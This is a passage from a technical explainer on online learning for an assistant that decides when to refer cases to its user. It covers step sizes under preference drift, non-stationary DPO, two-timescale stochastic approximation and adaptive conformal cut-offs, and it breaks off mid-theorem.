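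When moods last much longer than the tracker's memory, the tracker follows the mood, and its squared error levels off as it approaches the full variance of the noise, which is 1 in the scalar model. The tracker cannot distinguish a long bad mood from a change of preference.

### Starting fast and slowing to a critical step

A step of 0.016 is right for a learner already close to the target, but slow for one that isn't. In the scalar model, a starting error of 3 adds as much to the total squared error as noise and lag do over 24,000 labels.

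Cutler and colleagues work out when a learner should start with larger steps, for gradient methods on losses with curvature between μ and L. The answer depends on the ratio of drift per step to noise. If this ratio is at least √(μ/(16L³)), the learner should always use about the largest step the analysis allows, 1/(2L), because old readings become outdated before averaging them helps. In the scalar model, where μ and L are both 1, this means a drift of at least a quarter of the noise level, and a drift of 0.001 is far below that.

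In this low-drift regime, the step should shrink toward a critical value of (2v²/(μσ²))^(1/3), about 0.013 in the scalar model, and stay there. This value differs slightly from 0.016 because it minimizes a simplified bound, but the difference raises typical error by only 3%. The step shrinks in stages, each time moving halfway to the critical value: 0.5, 0.26, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04 and so on. This schedule lowers the bound on the time to reach the error floor from about 330 labels to about 60, for a starting error of 3 and leaving out constant factors.

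Most such bounds hold only on average over many possible runs, but a user experiences only one. Cutler and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for a single run. If extreme noise is rare enough, the squared error stays within a constant times log(1/δ) of the floor with probability at least 1 − δ.

However, the schedule helps only once. If the user takes a new job a year later, the learner is already at its critical step and needs about 180 labels to close 90% of the gap. It has to detect the change before it can speed up again. *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (Zhu, 2020) combines a test for sudden changes with a step size tuned from the data.

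Momentum is a less promising remedy. Many training programs use it, adding a fraction β (often 0.9) of the previous movement to each correction. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) shows that, at the same step size, momentum multiplies the noise term of the paper's error bound by 1/(1 − β), or ten for β = 0.9, and that strong momentum delays recovery after an abrupt change. The experiments included drifting regression problems and a small neural network, and in them momentum tracked worse as drift increased.

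Part of the penalty from momentum comes from comparing methods at equal step sizes. In the scalar model with steady drift, momentum of 0.9 with a step of 0.0016 produces practically the same noise and lag as a step of 0.016 without momentum, so momentum makes practically no difference there if the engineer lowers the step to compensate.

### Choosing a step without knowing the drift

These recommended steps all depend on the speed of drift and the level of noise, which an engineer doesn't know. Khodadadian suggests running several trackers at once, with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For 10,000 labels this takes 15 trackers, and the one with a step of 1/64 is almost exactly right for the scalar model. After each prediction, the method receives an extra observation of the current target and compares every tracker with it. The final estimate is an average of the trackers, weighted so that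 each tracker's weight shrinks exponentially with its accumulated squared distance from these observations.

The total squared error is at most that of the best tracker plus 8B² · log(number of trackers), provided the targets stay within a known distance B of some center. This penalty doesn't grow with the drift or the noise, but it comes to about 195 if the user's tolerance wanders between −3 and 3. Over 10,000 labels, that is 0.0195 per label, which is more than the best tracker's own error per label. An assistant that learns from one person would need several times as many labels for the guarantee to become useful.

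The extra observations are a bigger obstacle. Each must equal the current target on average, whatever has happened before. For the score learner, the target is the list of ideal weights θ, which users cannot report because they can only approve or object. Khodadadian obtains the observations from a simulator that can be run as often as necessary, but nobody has such a simulator of a user.

A system with unbiased observations of its target might not need the trackers, because it could smooth the observations instead. Khodadadian also gives a bound for this simpler method, and which bound is better depends on the noise. When every reading is already a noisy observation of a scalar target, as in the scalar model, an earlier method by Baby and Wang adapts to unknown drift without extra observations.

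A single step size may also not suit all of one user's preferences. Someone's view of small purchases may stay the same for years while their view of meetings changes every month. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) tests this kind of case with two weights, one constant and one that keeps flipping. A good method should learn a small step size for the first, to ignore noise, and a larger one for the second. RMSProp, a popular optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, doesn't move the step sizes toward those values. IDBD is designed to do so by adjusting each step size in the direction that reduces prediction error. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a long-term research program for agents that learn throughout their lives, likewise calls for agents to learn more slowly where the world seems stable and faster where it starts to change.

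### Forgetting old preferences

With a constant step size η, older readings count for less in the current estimate. Writing out the recursion shows that a reading from k steps ago has a weight of η(1 − η)^k. With a step size of 0.016, a reading loses half its weight after about 43 more readings.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply the same exponential forgetting to language models. Their starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), and a person prefers a to a′ with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)). Here σ is the logistic function again. The dynamic Bradley–Terry model lets the reward depend on time:

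P(a preferred to a′ at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

Non-stationary DPO is designed to learn the reward at the current time T from earlier comparisons. It multiplies the loss on a comparison from time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The discount corresponds to 1 − η, where η is the constant step size. As γ approaches 1, the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

The theory sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the total distance the true parameters travel and d is the number of parameters. For a simple class of models, the bound on the reward lost relative to the best policy is then of order d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. With B fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods on unchanging preferences. Under a steady drift, B grows with the data and the bound never goes to zero,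 as expected of a tracker. B is again unknown in advance.

The experiments with language models used Llama-2-7b-chat and simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one experiment, the source of the labels switched from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagreed from 50% to 100%. When disagreement was high and the switch was late, non-stationary DPO ranked new pairs correctly up to 20 percentage points more often than the ordinary methods. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and matched it when nothing changed.

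The discount of 0.95 explains much of this. If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but non-stationary DPO gives them about 65% of the weight. Ordinary DPO weights all comparisons equally, so if every old label is now wrong, it learns mostly from wrong labels.

Gradual drift gave similar results. When opinions on global issues moved step by step from typical American answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could in principle learn the change, made little difference. When the labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, non-stationary DPO's advantage was more than 10 points.

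These tests show that forgetting works when preferences change and the discount is about right, but none of them involved a real person's preferences changing. In the experiments with a sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a deployed system would not know. In a smaller synthetic test, γ values from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy, which is consistent with the scalar model's tolerance for moderate errors in the step size. The method still produces a model that does not update after training.

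Discounting by date also reduces the weight of rare events along with outdated ones, a weakness these tests don't cover. With a discount of 0.95 per week, an objection to last year's insurance renewal has 7% of its original weight when the next renewal arrives, even if the user still objects just as strongly. The score learner's update partly avoids this problem because a weight changes only when a case that uses it produces a label.

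Later work has applied the idea to shorter periods. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds time decay to preference training for long conversations, where a user's latest message may override an earlier one. It uses the original model as an anchor to keep the language fluent, and changes its strength over time.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) question whether recent answers deserve more weight at all. Over three to five sessions, they asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time. Some seemed to be revising their views, and others seemed to be answering inconsistently. Giving recent answers more weight suits the first group, but the second needs a method that tolerates noise. It is rarely possible to tell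 from the choices alone which group a person belongs to.

In the scalar model, if the user isn't changing, a tracker with a step of 0.016 has a permanent typical error of 0.09, whereas plain averaging reaches 0.01 after 10,000 labels. If the user is changing by 0.001 per label, plain averaging is off by 5 after the same number of labels, and the tracker by 0.11. An engineer who can't tell change from noise therefore risks much less by using a constant step than by averaging all the labels equally, as long as the noise averages out.

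## Running the loops at different speeds

The tracking results above assume that outside causes move a learner's target. In the assistant, some of the movement comes from the other learner, because each learner's changes affect the data the other learns from. Timescale separation makes this interaction easier to analyze by running one loop much faster than the other. The slow loop barely moves while the fast one settles, so an engineer can study the fast loop as if the slow one were frozen, and the slow loop as if the fast one had already settled.

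### Letting one loop settle first

Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, start with a cruder procedure, which in the assistant would mean freezing the cut-off, running the score learner until its weights stop changing, moving the cut-off once, and repeating. This works, but the wait between moves has to get longer each time. They credit Vivek Borkar's 1997 work with the alternative of updating both loops at every step but giving one a much smaller step size. With step sizes of α = 0.01 for the fast loop and β = 0.0001 for the slow one, the fast loop closes 99% of its gap in 500 steps, and the slow loop closes 5%.

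A small example shows how the slow loop then behaves. Let x be the fast value and y the slow one, both measured from a common resting point. The fast value moves toward p·y and the slow one toward q·x:

dx/dt = −(x − p·y)

dy/dt = −(β/α) · (y − q·x)

If β/α is tiny, x reaches p·y before y has moved noticeably. Substituting p·y for x in the second line gives dy/dt = −(β/α) · (1 − p·q) · y. The slow value y therefore decays to zero if p·q is below 1 and grows without bound if p·q is above 1. *Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same substitution, with matrices in place of p and q, to explain the standard stability conditions for linear systems.

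In general, the fast loop must settle on a single point h(y) for each fixed slow value y, and the slow loop must converge when it responds to h(y). Both step sizes must go to zero while their sums grow without limit, as for a single loop. The ratio β/α must also become small enough. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that the threshold depends on functions that are typically unknown, so the safe choice is to let the ratio go to zero.

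Running the loops at different speeds does not make every coupled system stable. In the circle of three values from the first section, where each value moves toward 1.2 times the one before it, different speeds slow the growth of a deviation but can't stop it. If one of the three influences has the opposite sign, different speeds let the circle stay stable at larger multipliers. The limit is about 2 when all the loops run at the same speed, and about 5 when each loop runs ten times slower than the one before.

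The older theory of tracking also has a fast and a slow component, but its slow component is the outside world, which the learner doesn't affect. Konda and Tsitsiklis allow each component to affect the other. This is closer to the assistant's situation, because its learners affect each other and its behavior affects the user.

### How fast the loops converge

In linear systems with shrinking steps, the fast loop's lag makes no difference in the long run. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the slow loop's error eventually has the same spread as if the fast loop solved its own equation at every step, leaving only the noise. Kong and colleagues add that each loop's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to its own step size, and no faster. Averaging all past estimates brings the typical error of both loops down to the order of 1/√n after n steps, so the fast loop no longer has to be the noisier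 one.

Nonlinear systems are harder because the fast loop's errors may not cancel when they reach the slow loop. Until recently, the best general bound on the mean squared error after k steps was of order 1/k^(2/3). Chandak improved this to 1/k^a for any a below 1, using step sizes of order 1/k^a in the fast loop and 1/k in the slow loop. The proof splits the slow estimate into a running average of its own noise and a remainder. The average shrinks quickly, and the remainder moves almost smoothly, so the fast loop can track it much more easily.

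The full rate of 1/k is also possible if both step sizes shrink as 1/k, but then their ratio stays constant and has to be below a cap. The cap depends on how strongly the loops affect each other, which an engineer would have to know in advance. Letting the ratio go to zero avoids this requirement but makes the rate slightly slower.

A slow loop converges far more slowly when nothing steadily pulls it toward a single value. This could happen to the threshold bandit if the objection rate were the same over a whole range of scores, so that every cut-off in that range was equally good. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2025) studies slow loops that never push two values further apart but may not bring them closer together. The bound shrinks at a rate of about 1/k^(1/4), and it measures only how far the slow loop is from standing still, not how far it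 is from a particular value.

| System | Fast and slow step sizes | Bound on the squared error | Value after 10,000 steps, with all constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (slow loop) | 1/k^0.6 and 1/k | 1/k | 0.0001 |
| Nonlinear, earlier bound | 1/k^(2/3) and 1/k | 1/k^(2/3) | 0.0022 |
| Nonlinear, ratio goes to zero | 1/k^0.9 and 1/k | 1/k^0.9 | 0.00025 |
| Nonlinear, ratio below a cap | both of order 1/k | 1/k | 0.0001 |
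| Slow loop without a steady pull | about 1/k^0.5 and 1/k^0.75 | about 1/k^0.25 | 0.1 |

Chandak left open whether a nonlinear slow loop could reach 1/k with a much larger fast step, but suspected that it couldn't. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* that the answer depends on how smoothly the slow loop responds to errors in the fast one. Suppose the fast estimate is 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half. These errors cancel if the slow loop responds in proportion to them, but if it responds to their absolute size, it gets a push of 0.1 every time, which averaging doesn't remove.

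They describe the part of the response that isn't proportional by an exponent 1 + ρ, where ρ = 0 allows a sharp kink, as in the absolute value, and ρ = 1 means a smooth curve. The slow loop's mean squared error is then of order

1/k + 1/k^(a(1+ρ))

With a = 0.6 and all constants equal to 1, the second term after 10,000 steps is 0.004 for a kink and 0.00002 for a smooth curve. A matching lower bound shows that an unmodified slow loop can't do better in the worst case. So a nonlinear system can converge at the full rate if it is smooth enough.

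### Constant steps

An assistant that has to follow a changing user can't let its steps shrink to zero. Lamouri and colleagues study two nonlinear loops with constant steps and prove that, once the effect of the starting values has faded, the mean squared error of both loops is at most of order

α + β²/α²

The first term is the scatter that noise causes in the fast loop, and the second is lag. The slow loop can move by order β per step, which moves the fast loop's target h(y) by a similar amount. The fast loop therefore trails its target by about β/α, just as a single tracker trails a drifting target by v/η. Both errors also affect the slow loop because it responds to the fast loop's actual value, not to h(y).

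With all constants set to 1, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001 give a mean squared error of 0.02, half of it from lag. Raising β to 0.003 gives 0.10, nine tenths of it from lag. Lag adds no more error than noise if β is at most α^(3/2), which is 0.001 for α = 0.01. Chandak's theorem for slow loops without a steady pull requires the same condition, β² ≤ α³. *Non-Expansive Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) also derives it, and shows that a worst-case bound on the fast loop's tracking error has to include a lag term.

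The theorem of Lamouri and colleagues suits the assistant in one important respect, because it allows the next observation to depend on the previous one and on the current estimates in both loops, provided that a small change in either estimate changes the probabilities for that observation only slightly. This condition is plausible if the user's cases have widely spread scores, so that moving the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.21 changes only a few referrals. It is less plausible if a large share of the inbox consists of nearly identical weekly invoices that all score 0.205. The theorem also requires both estimates to stay within a bounded region and both loops to have a steady pull toward their resting points.

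If β is at most α^(3/2), the bound is of order α, and Lamouri and colleagues prove that this can't be improved in general. In their example, the fast value x fluctuates around zero and doesn't depend on the slow value y, which moves toward |x|. The correct slow value is 0. But with α = 0.01, x is typically off by about 0.035, so |x| averages about 0.028, and y settles there. Slowing the slow loop further reduces y's fluctuations around 0.028 but doesn't bring it closer to 0.

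In a linear system, the positive and negative errors would cancel, and the slow loop's mean squared error would be of order β + α². With α = 0.01, β = 0.0001 and constants of 1, that is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for the nonlinear bound. Lamouri and colleagues suspect that the larger error requires a kink like the one in |x|, and in one of their simulations, a smooth system had a smaller error than the bound. This agrees with Sarkar and Aggarwal's result for shrinking steps. The error for smooth loops is therefore probably closer to the linear case.

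Lamouri and colleagues also bound the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. If the loops respond smoothly, this error too is at most of order α + β²/α². In the first numerical example, that means an average error of 0.02, whereas a mean squared error of 0.02 alone would allow an average error of 0.14. Averaging a smooth system's estimates over time could therefore remove much of the remaining error, as long as the user doesn't change.

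The lag term is less certain than the noise term. Lamouri and colleagues found an example in which the error is β²/α², but the slow value in it keeps moving away from the fast one, which violates the assumption that the slow value has a resting point. They found no such example that meets all their assumptions, and say that a very different proof might remove the term.

This is expected because a slow loop that has settled jitters around its resting point, so its moves mostly cancel before the fast loop falls far behind. For example, suppose two loops are linear, the slow one does not depend on the fast one, the fast one tracks the slow one, and the noise has variance 1. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the slow loop's movement adds only about 0.00005 to the fast loop's mean squared error, compared with 0.01 in the bound.

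### When preferences drift too

The result of Lamouri and colleagues assumes a fixed resting point. If the slow loop's target instead moves by v per step, the slow loop trails it by about v/β. Adding the square of this lag gives

mean squared error ≈ α + β²/α² + v²/β²

This illustration sets all constants to 1 and is not a theorem. Low noise requires a small α, separation requires β to be far below α, and tracking requires β to be well above v. When v is 0.001, this leaves little room for β between v and α.

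For a given fast step α, the best slow step β is √(v·α). The best α is then √(2v), which gives a mean squared error of 2√(2v). With v = 0.001, α is 0.045, β is 0.0067 and the error is 0.09. The error of a single loop with the same constants is α + v²/α², which is about 0.02 at its lowest. When the assistant scores a case at 20%, the actual rate of objection is typically between 16% and 25% with two loops, and between 18% and 22% with one.

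| Fast step α | Slow step β | Error without drift | Error with v = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.045 | 0.0067 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The setting in the first row is the best for a user whose preferences stay fixed and by far the worst for a user whose preferences change. An engineer who tests the two loops on a fixed set of preferences would therefore choose it.

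Slower drift also reduces the error by a smaller factor with two loops than with one. If the user changes ten times more slowly, the two-loop error falls from 0.09 to 0.03, and the single-loop error falls from 0.02 to 0.004.

But most of the gap between one loop and two comes from the uncertain lag term. A slow loop that follows a drifting target moves by only v per step on average, which is much less than β. If the middle term is v²/α² instead of β²/α², the best total falls to about 0.024, with both step sizes at 0.016, and accuracy would be no reason to separate the loops. The best total under this worst-case formula is 0.09, but a well-behaved system might do several times better.

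### What is proved for coupled loops under drift

Khodadadian proves tracking bounds for two linear loops whose equations change over time. In the more general result, the loops can influence each other, and the distance between the combined state and its moving resting point must shrink by at least a fraction δ at every step, apart from noise and drift. Over T steps, the total squared error is at most

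D²/δ + s²T/(δ(2 − δ)) + W/δ²

D and W are defined as in the single-loop bound, but for the combined state, and s² is the noise that enters that state at each step.

This bound is lower when the loops run at equal speeds. The combined state can't settle faster than its slow part, so with unit constants δ is about β, while s² is about α² + β². If the resting point moves by 0.001 per step, the bound is about 0.18 per step at the step sizes that were best in the illustration, 0.045 and 0.0067. With both step sizes at 0.013, it is about 0.02, the same as for a single loop. Unequal speeds raise the bound because the proof applies the slow loop's rate of forgetting to the fast loop's noise as well. Two linear loops can therefore have a good guarantee without running at different speeds, but only if their combined distance shrinks at every step, which fails when they strongly amplify each other.

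Khodadadian's other result gives each loop its own bound, but applies only if the slow loop does not depend on the fast one. The slow loop then has the single-loop bound, which is 0.012 per step with the scalar model's numbers. In the fast loop's bound, the noise and lag terms are three times their usual size because noise in the two loops may be correlated. The fast loop's target moves when the equations change and when the slow loop moves, and the slow loop's movement again adds a term of order β²/α².

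Neither result fully covers the assistant. The threshold bandit depends on the scores, so each learner depends on the other. Like the single-loop theorem, both results leave out drift that the assistant causes. The score and the referral rule are also nonlinear.

### Which loop should be fast?

Designers of reinforcement learning algorithms can also choose which loop runs faster. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates how good the current behavior is, and the actor improves the behavior. The critic normally runs faster so that the actor can rely on its estimates. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the speeds and proves that the algorithm still converges. The reversed algorithm imitates value iteration, a different standard method, and performs about as well as the usual order in experiments. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*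 (2024) extends the reversal to critics that approximate their estimates with a formula, and finds that, in theory, the reversed order needs less data than the usual one.

In the assistant, the score learner is roughly the critic and the threshold bandit the actor. If the score learner is fast and the logistic formula is right, a settled score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of an objection. The cut-off's target is then c, the relative weight of an interruption, however tolerant the user is. Drift in the user's tolerance therefore moves only the fast loop's target. The cut-off can move very slowly without falling behind, so the term v²/β² drops out, and the error in the illustration returns to about 0.02. If the formula is only approximate, the cut-off's target will move somewhat as the user changes, but probably by much less than the scores do.

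A fast threshold bandit has to compensate for outdated scores. Suppose the user becomes stricter by 0.5 about everything. A case that still scores 0.13 now draws an objection 20% of the time, so the cut-off falls from 0.20 to 0.13. The assistant then refers the right cases even though all its scores are wrong. The best argument for a fast threshold is that a single number can correct any error that affects all cases equally.

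Moving the cut-off can't correct an error that affects only some cases. Suppose the user becomes stricter by 1 about meetings but not about purchases, and the cases near the cut-off are split evenly between the two. The cut-off settles at about 0.12, where the average objection rate is 20%. The assistant now asks about purchases that the user objects to only 12% of the time, and acts alone on meetings that the user objects to up to 28% of the time. A fast score learner would raise the scores of meetings and leave the scores of purchases unchanged.

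The supply of labels also favors a fast score learner, because the threshold bandit learns only from cases just above the cut-off. If these make up 10 of the 109 labels from every 1,000 cases, the score learner gets about 11 times as many corrections and learns about 11 times as fast when the step sizes are equal. For the threshold bandit to be ten times faster than the score learner, its step size would need to be about 110 times as large. With steps of 0.001 for the score and 0.11 for the cut-off, noise alone would typically move the cut-off about 0.1 away from its target of 0.2. In the scalar model, the score would also lag by about 9, which would make it useless.

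A fast score learner is therefore the better default for this assistant. Neither order protects against reflexive approvals, which lower the scores if the score learner is fast and raise the cut-off if the threshold bandit is fast. The assistant refers fewer cases either way.

### Three or more speeds

The user's changing tolerance is a third loop. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) proves convergence for any number of loops at separate speeds. Each loop settles for any given values of the slower loops. In the assistant, the weights would settle for each cut-off and tolerance, the cut-off would settle for each tolerance, and the tolerance would approach whatever level the assistant's settled behavior produces.

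Engineers don't control how fast the user adapts. To converge under constant noise, the software must take smaller and smaller steps, but users don't slow down to match. If a user's tolerance closes 0.1% of its gap per step and the software's step size is 1/k at step k, the software becomes the slower of the two after 1,000 steps. The planned order of speeds then reverses, and the user comes to accept each version of the assistant. With constant steps, the order lasts only if the user is slower than both learners from the start.

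Sarkar and Aggarwal use a third loop for a different purpose. It runs at an intermediate speed, estimates how much the fast loop's errors push the slow loop, and subtracts that push. This restores the full 1/k rate even when the response has a kink. With a kink and fast steps of 1/k^0.6, the third loop could use steps of 1/k^0.7 and the slow loop steps of 1/k. After 10,000 steps, the fast, third and slow loops would have step sizes of 0.004, 0.0016 and 0.0001. However, the method has to observe the push separately from the rest of the slow loop's update. In a general nonlinear system, that would require knowing the settled value h(y), which Sarkar and Aggarwal acknowledge is typically unknown.

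Each additional learned quantity could also make tracking harder. For example, the assistant might also learn its exploration rate, in a third and slowest loop whose target drifts with the user. Adding another worst-case lag term of the same form to the illustration raises the best mean squared error at v = 0.001 from 0.09 to about 0.24. As before, much of that increase may come from the bound rather than the system, but no theorem yet shows how much.

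## Bounding the average error without assumptions about drift

Most of the tracking bounds above depend on how fast the user changes. A fourth group of methods doesn't model drift, but gives a weaker guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee for each prediction is impossible if the data can be any sequence. These methods therefore control the error rate averaged over time.

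### Moving the cut-off after every outcome

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents the best-known method, adaptive conformal inference. It takes any prediction model and produces ranges that should contain the next outcome a set share of the time, such as 90%. It aims for wider ranges after a miss and slightly narrower ones after a hit.

The same rule can set the assistant's cut-off. Suppose for now that the user reviews every case in the end, including those the assistant handled alone. Consider only the cases to which the user objects. Let m be 1 if the assistant acted alone on such a case (a miss) and 0 if it referred the case (a catch). With a target miss rate ε and a step size η,

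λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (ε − m(t))

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the cut-off by 0.045, so the assistant refers more cases. A catch raises it by 0.005.

The proof has two steps. First, the cut-off can't run away. If it falls below 0, the assistant refers everything, so the next outcome is a catch and the cut-off rises. If it exceeds 1, the assistant refers nothing, so the next outcome is a miss and the cut-off falls. It therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Second, adding up the updates over T cases cancels every value of the cut-off except the first and the last:

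misses/T − ε = (λ(1) − λ(T+1)) / (ηT)

The average error differs from its target by the cut-off's net movement divided by the product of the step size η and the number of cases. The net movement is at most 1 + η, so with η = 0.05 the miss rate is within 2.1 percentage points of the 10% target after 1,000 cases and within 0.21 points after 10,000.

The proof doesn't use probability. The cases can come from a user who changes steadily, from one who reacts to the assistant, or from an opponent who picks each case to cause trouble. The score can be good or bad, and it can change every day.

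Larger steps always tighten this bound, whereas a tracker has a best step size beyond which noise dominates. With η = 1, the miss rate after 1,000 cases is within 0.2 points of the target. But the cut-off then falls by 0.9 after every miss and rises by 0.1 after every catch, so it sweeps across most of the range of scores regardless of what the user wants. Choosing the step size by this bound alone would therefore make the assistant useless, even though its average miss rate would be very close to the target.

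The method works well in practice with moderate steps. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. A version with a fixed error level fell far short of 90% coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For all 12 stocks, the adaptive version's coverage over 500-day windows stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the idea directly to decisions, such as how cautiously a robot should move among pedestrians. The proof requires a setting that is known to be safe. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) requires the average loss to fall to the target or below within a fixed number of steps whenever the threshold stays at or below some level. For the assistant, referring everything to the user is safe by definition if acting alone is the only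 thing counted as an error. If harm also counts, a user who approves a fraudulent invoice without reading it can make even that setting unsafe, and the bound no longer follows.

The cancellation argument also applies to the score learner. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that many standard learners with constant steps drive their average correction to zero on any data, provided their estimates don't grow too fast. For the score learner, this means the average score of the referred cases approaches the share that drew an objection. If the constant term in θ has moved by 5 after 10,000 referrals with a step of 0.05, the two differ by 0.01. The average can still be right when the score is wrong every week, for example if the score is 0.4 in weeks when the user never objects and 0 in weeks when the user objects 40% of the time. The paper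 also proves that neither a correct average nor a small total loss implies the other.

### Combining convergence with protection

A constant step keeps the cut-off moving even if the user never changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that when cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a constant step repeatedly leads to both extremes, where the assistant refers everything or nothing.

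The assistant is much more likely to end up referring everything than referring nothing. Suppose the scores of the cases that draw objections are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the right cut-off for a 10% miss rate is 0.1. With a step of 0.05, three misses in a row from there are enough to make the assistant refer everything. To refer nothing, it would need about 180 catches in a row, each less likely than the last, which will not happen in practice.

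Shrinking steps remove the oscillation. For scores between 0 and 1, the average error is then within (1 + η(1))/(η(T) · T) of the target on any data. If the cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the cut-off converges to the right value under the two Robbins–Monro conditions. Steps of 1/t^0.6 provide both guarantees. The convergence proof allows the score to keep changing during training, as long as it eventually settles. Neither the score nor the cut-off has to update much faster than the other, because every case gets a label, so the cut-off can't affect the score's training data.

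Angelopoulos and colleagues compared shrinking steps of 1/t^0.6 with a constant step of 0.05 on electricity demand in New South Wales and on 45,000 photographs. Average coverage over the whole run was nearly the same. Coverage at each moment, estimated from separate data, was much steadier with the shrinking steps. But over windows of 1,000 cases, the constant step came closer to the target, because it made up for each unlucky streak of misses with ranges that were far too wide.

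The steadier method reacts more slowly. After 10,000 cases, a step size of 1/t^0.6 has shrunk to 0.004, and lowering the cut-off by 0.5 takes about 140 misses in a row, compared with 12 for a constant step size of 0.05. The guarantee that holds for any data is also weaker, because after 10,000 cases it only places the average error within 5 percentage points of the target, instead of within 0.21. An engineer can increase the step size again after a suspected change. The average still converges if such resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast.

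Part of this conflict is unavoidable. With a perfect cut-off and a 10% miss rate, 10,000 cases produce about 1,000 misses, and chance alone typically moves that count by 30. With a constant step of 0.05, the count always stays within 21 of its target, so extra misses have to follow a lucky streak.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine how much this costs. They require the average error to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on any data, so a larger β means a stricter limit. They then ask how closely a method can match a perfect threshold if the data turn out to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Measured as the expected number of cases in which the method and the perfect threshold differ on whether they make an error, the best achievable total is of order

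T^max(1/2, β)

Up to β = 1/2, the limit does not increase the order of the total error, because learning the right threshold already produces errors of order √T. Above 1/2, the forced corrections dominate. Shrinking steps produce more errors than necessary at every β strictly between 0 and 1, with a total of order T^((1+β)/2). For β = 1/2, 10,000 cases and constants of 1, they lead to 1,000 disagreements instead of 100.

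The paper's better method calculates the threshold from all past cases and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the limit. The assistant would therefore refer a case, whatever its score, when one more miss would exceed the limit. The method also forces a miss when there have been too few, which an assistant has no reason to do. The paper's result for unequal upper and lower limits implies that a cap on misses alone does not worsen the rate, however strict the cap is.

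Gui and colleagues leave drift as an open question. Their threshold weights old and new cases equally, so it would lag behind a changing user, as any running average would. The assistant would still stay within the cap, but by alternating between applying an outdated threshold and referring every case.

### Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking

All these methods assume that every case gets a label, but the assistant gets labels only for the cases it refers. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) studies an update that pauses when no label arrives. The average error then covers only the labeled rounds, and extending it to the others requires a further assumption. That assumption would be hard to defend for the assistant, because the unlabeled cases are the ones it classified as harmless.

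Kiyani and colleagues replace the assumption with random referrals. Their algorithm, Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking (SOS), decides when an AI agent should get help from a person, a tool or a database. It is designed to limit missed support, the share of cases where help would have mattered but the agent acted alone. In the inbox example, help matters when the user would object. They also prove that if the probability that help matters were known, the policy with the fewest referrals for a given miss rate would refer cases where that probability exceeds a cut-off.

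SOS refers every case at or above the cut-off, and each case below it with probability μ, the exploration rate. Let p be the resulting probability of referral, so p is 1 or μ. As before, r is 1 for a referred case and y is 1 for an objection. The cut-off's update is then

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (r·y/p) · (ε − (1 − p))

Dividing by p is called importance weighting. If the algorithm refers 10% of the low-scoring cases, it counts each objection there as ten. With μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, such an objection lowers the cut-off by 0.4, and an objection to a high-scoring case raises it by 0.005. Approvals leave it unchanged.

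These unequal moves balance at the target. Suppose that 111 of 1,000 cases that would draw an objection score below the cut-off. SOS refers about 11 of them at random and misses the other 100, or 10% of the 1,000. The 11 finds lower the cut-off by about 4.4 in total, and the 889 catches above the cut-off raise it by the same amount. But the cut-off swings sharply with these settings, because it takes 80 catches to undo a single find.

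Each referral also updates the score at the same time, moving θ in the direction that reduces (s − y)², again with weight 1/p. The score learner in the running example instead gives all labels equal weight.

The main result, Theorem 4.1, covers any run in which N cases would have drawn an objection. If ε is below 1 − μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the miss rate is at most

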